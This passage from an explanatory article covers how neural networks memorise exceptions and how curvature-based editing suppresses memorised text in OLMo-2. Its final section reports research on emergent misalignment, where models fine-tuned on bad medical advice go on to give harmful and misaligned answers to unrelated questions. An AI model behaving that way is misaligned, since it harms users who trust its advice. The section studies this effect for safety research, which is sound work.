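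In addition tasks, memorising changed the activity of individual neurons. One model had memorised 3536 + 4028 = 6108, although the correct sum is 7564. Before the model memorised this answer, one of its neurons was active for sums between 7,000 and 9,000, among others. Afterwards, the neuron's overall pattern was similar, but its activity on this sum had fallen from 2.07 to 0.18. The model had stored the exception as a small change to its mechanism for adding.

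When a model stores memorised answers as corrections to a rule's output, it is harder to think of memorising and generalising as separate circuits that compete. Varma and colleagues describe circuits that can each produce the training answers alone, so one can grow while the other shrinks. A correction can't replace the rule in this way because it depends on the rule's output. The parameters that compute the rule also serve the memorised answers, so their contribution to the model's complexity can't be assigned to just one solution. The structure is closer to the code that states a rule and then lists its exceptions.

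The idea that memorising and generalising use separate circuits still fits some networks. When Doshi and colleagues removed the neurons that computed the rule, their network still gave the memorised answers. They had corrupted 35 per cent of the answers instead of 5 per cent, and used a different kind of network. In grokking, the network also memorises before it has a working rule to build on. Whether the two solutions share circuits may therefore depend on which one the network learns first.

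### Separating memories by curvature

Large language models memorise a great deal, and nobody has a complete list of what they have memorised. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, looked for a way to find memorised content without such a list (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025, *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*).

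The method relies on curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the parameters move in a given direction. The curvature is high for a single memorised example because a small change to the relevant parameters destroys the memory. But the curvature in that direction is low when averaged over many examples. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 on each of 1,000 examples, and another has a curvature of 100 on one example and 0 on the rest. The averages are 1 and 0.1, so the direction used for a single memory is flatter on average.

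Merullo and colleagues used this to edit OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters:

1. They ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model and recorded the signals entering selected parameter matrices and the gradients coming out.
2. From these they estimated the average curvature, and split each matrix into components ordered from high to low curvature.
3. They kept the components with the highest curvature until these accounted for 60 per cent of the total, and set the rest to zero. They did this in three of the model's 32 layers.

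The edit cut the share of a set of memorised passages that the model completed word for word from 99.9 to 3.4 per cent. For famous quotations, which the researchers had not used in choosing the settings, the share fell from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent. A rival method that trains on examples of what to forget left the share for quotations at 60 per cent.

The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its loss by about 0.18 per token. Its effect on other abilities varied widely:

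| Ability | Share of original accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99 |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86 |
| Mathematics | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16 |

Accuracy fell most on rare facts, by 78 per cent for naming the heads of companies, and hardly changed on common facts such as a country's largest city. The method should produce this pattern, because a fact that appears often in the text affects the loss on many examples.

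The damage to arithmetic is harder to interpret. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as before but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220. Addition has been this subject's standard example of a rule, yet here it behaves more like recited text. The model may have memorised many small sums, or it may have precise components for addition that little other text uses. The researchers cannot tell which. Low average curvature shows that few examples use a component, but not that the component is a lookup table.

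The evidence is clearer for an image classifier trained with 10 per cent wrong labels, because the labels it had to memorise were known. The edit cut the share of wrong labels it reproduced from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent. It gave the true label for 66.5 per cent of the mislabelled images, up from 10.5 per cent, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. Removing the exceptions left mostly the rule, as one would expect if the network had stored them as corrections to it.

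Curvature may not be essential to the method. Merullo and colleagues also tried removing the weakest patterns in a parameter matrix without using data. With suitable settings, this suppressed recitation in the larger language model about as well as the curvature-based edit, but it did worse on the image classifier and on quotations in a smaller language model. They do not claim to have erased the memories, which may return with further training. Goodfire's plain-language account, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, describes the edit as sometimes heavy-handed.

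Singular learning theory associates the flatness of a whole solution with its simplicity, whereas Merullo and colleagues compare directions within one trained network, so their results don't necessarily contradict the theory. A direction can be flat because the network doesn't use it at all or because only a few examples depend on it.

### When the simpler solution is the unwanted one

In the modular addition experiments, the solution researchers hoped for also had the smaller norm. This is not always true in fine-tuning, where developers train a finished model further on a small dataset. A model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow field can start to behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect in three model families and in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters.

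Turner, Soligo, Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated why fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful data can make it broadly misaligned in a 2025 research update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. They fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of new medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general questions unrelated to medicine.

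They also tried to train a model to give bad advice only on medical questions. Mixing in good advice from other fields did not work. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad, and with a smaller share of bad examples it learned neither behaviour well. They succeeded by adding a penalty for any change in the model's answers outside medicine. This model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

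Both solutions give bad advice on medical questions that were not in the training data, so neither is a lookup table. They differ in how far they generalise. The broad solution amounts to "give harmful answers", and the narrow one to "give harmful answers if the question is medical".

Turner and colleagues compared the two in three ways:

- They scaled the parameters added in fine-tuning up and down and measured the training loss at each norm. The broad solution reached a lower loss with a smaller norm. Even at its own best norm, which was typically larger, the narrow solution had a higher loss.
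- They added random noise to these parameters. The loss of the narrow solution rose faster.
- They removed the penalty on changes outside medicine and continued training from the narrow solution. The model went back to being broadly misaligned.

The broad solution is thus more efficient in Varma and colleagues' sense. But the two solutions have different training losses, so this is not a clean test of the complexity argument. Gradient descent could have returned to the broad solution just because its loss is lower. The narrow solution also came from training with an extra penalty, so it isn't surprising that it fits the medical examples less well.

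One reason suggested in the discussion below the post for the higher loss was that the narrow solution has to classify each question as medical or not. Advice about jaw pain, for instance, might count as dental. A model that is only 95 per cent sure that a question calls for bad advice will give that advice a lower probability, which raises its cross-entropy loss. The broad solution does not need to classify the question. Nobody had yet tested this explanation directly.

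The norm in these experiments measures only the change from the original chat model, so how simple a solution is depends on what that model has already learned. The broad solution is simple by this measure if the model already has a general concept of harmful behaviour. Consistent with this, the broad solution changed the model's answers about twice as much as the narrow one, on both medical and general questions, even though it worked with a smaller norm. It remains unknown why pretraining would produce a concept that fine-tuning can use so easily.

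In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report results that support parts of this account. They tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one fine-tuning task, and none produced a model that was better behaved in general at a similar or lower training loss. They also found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning helped predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards.

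The effect may be less robust than these studies suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also induced misalignment by narrow fine-tuning, but found the results depended heavily on minor features of the data. A few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but the researchers traced most of this apparent recovery to differences in response length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says the reason for such broad generalisation is still contested.

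In modular addition, more training sums soon rule out a wrong rule such as a + b, but more medical examples would not rule out the broad solution, because the broad and narrow solutions differ only on questions outside medicine. A stronger penalty on parameter norm would probably favour the broad solution further.
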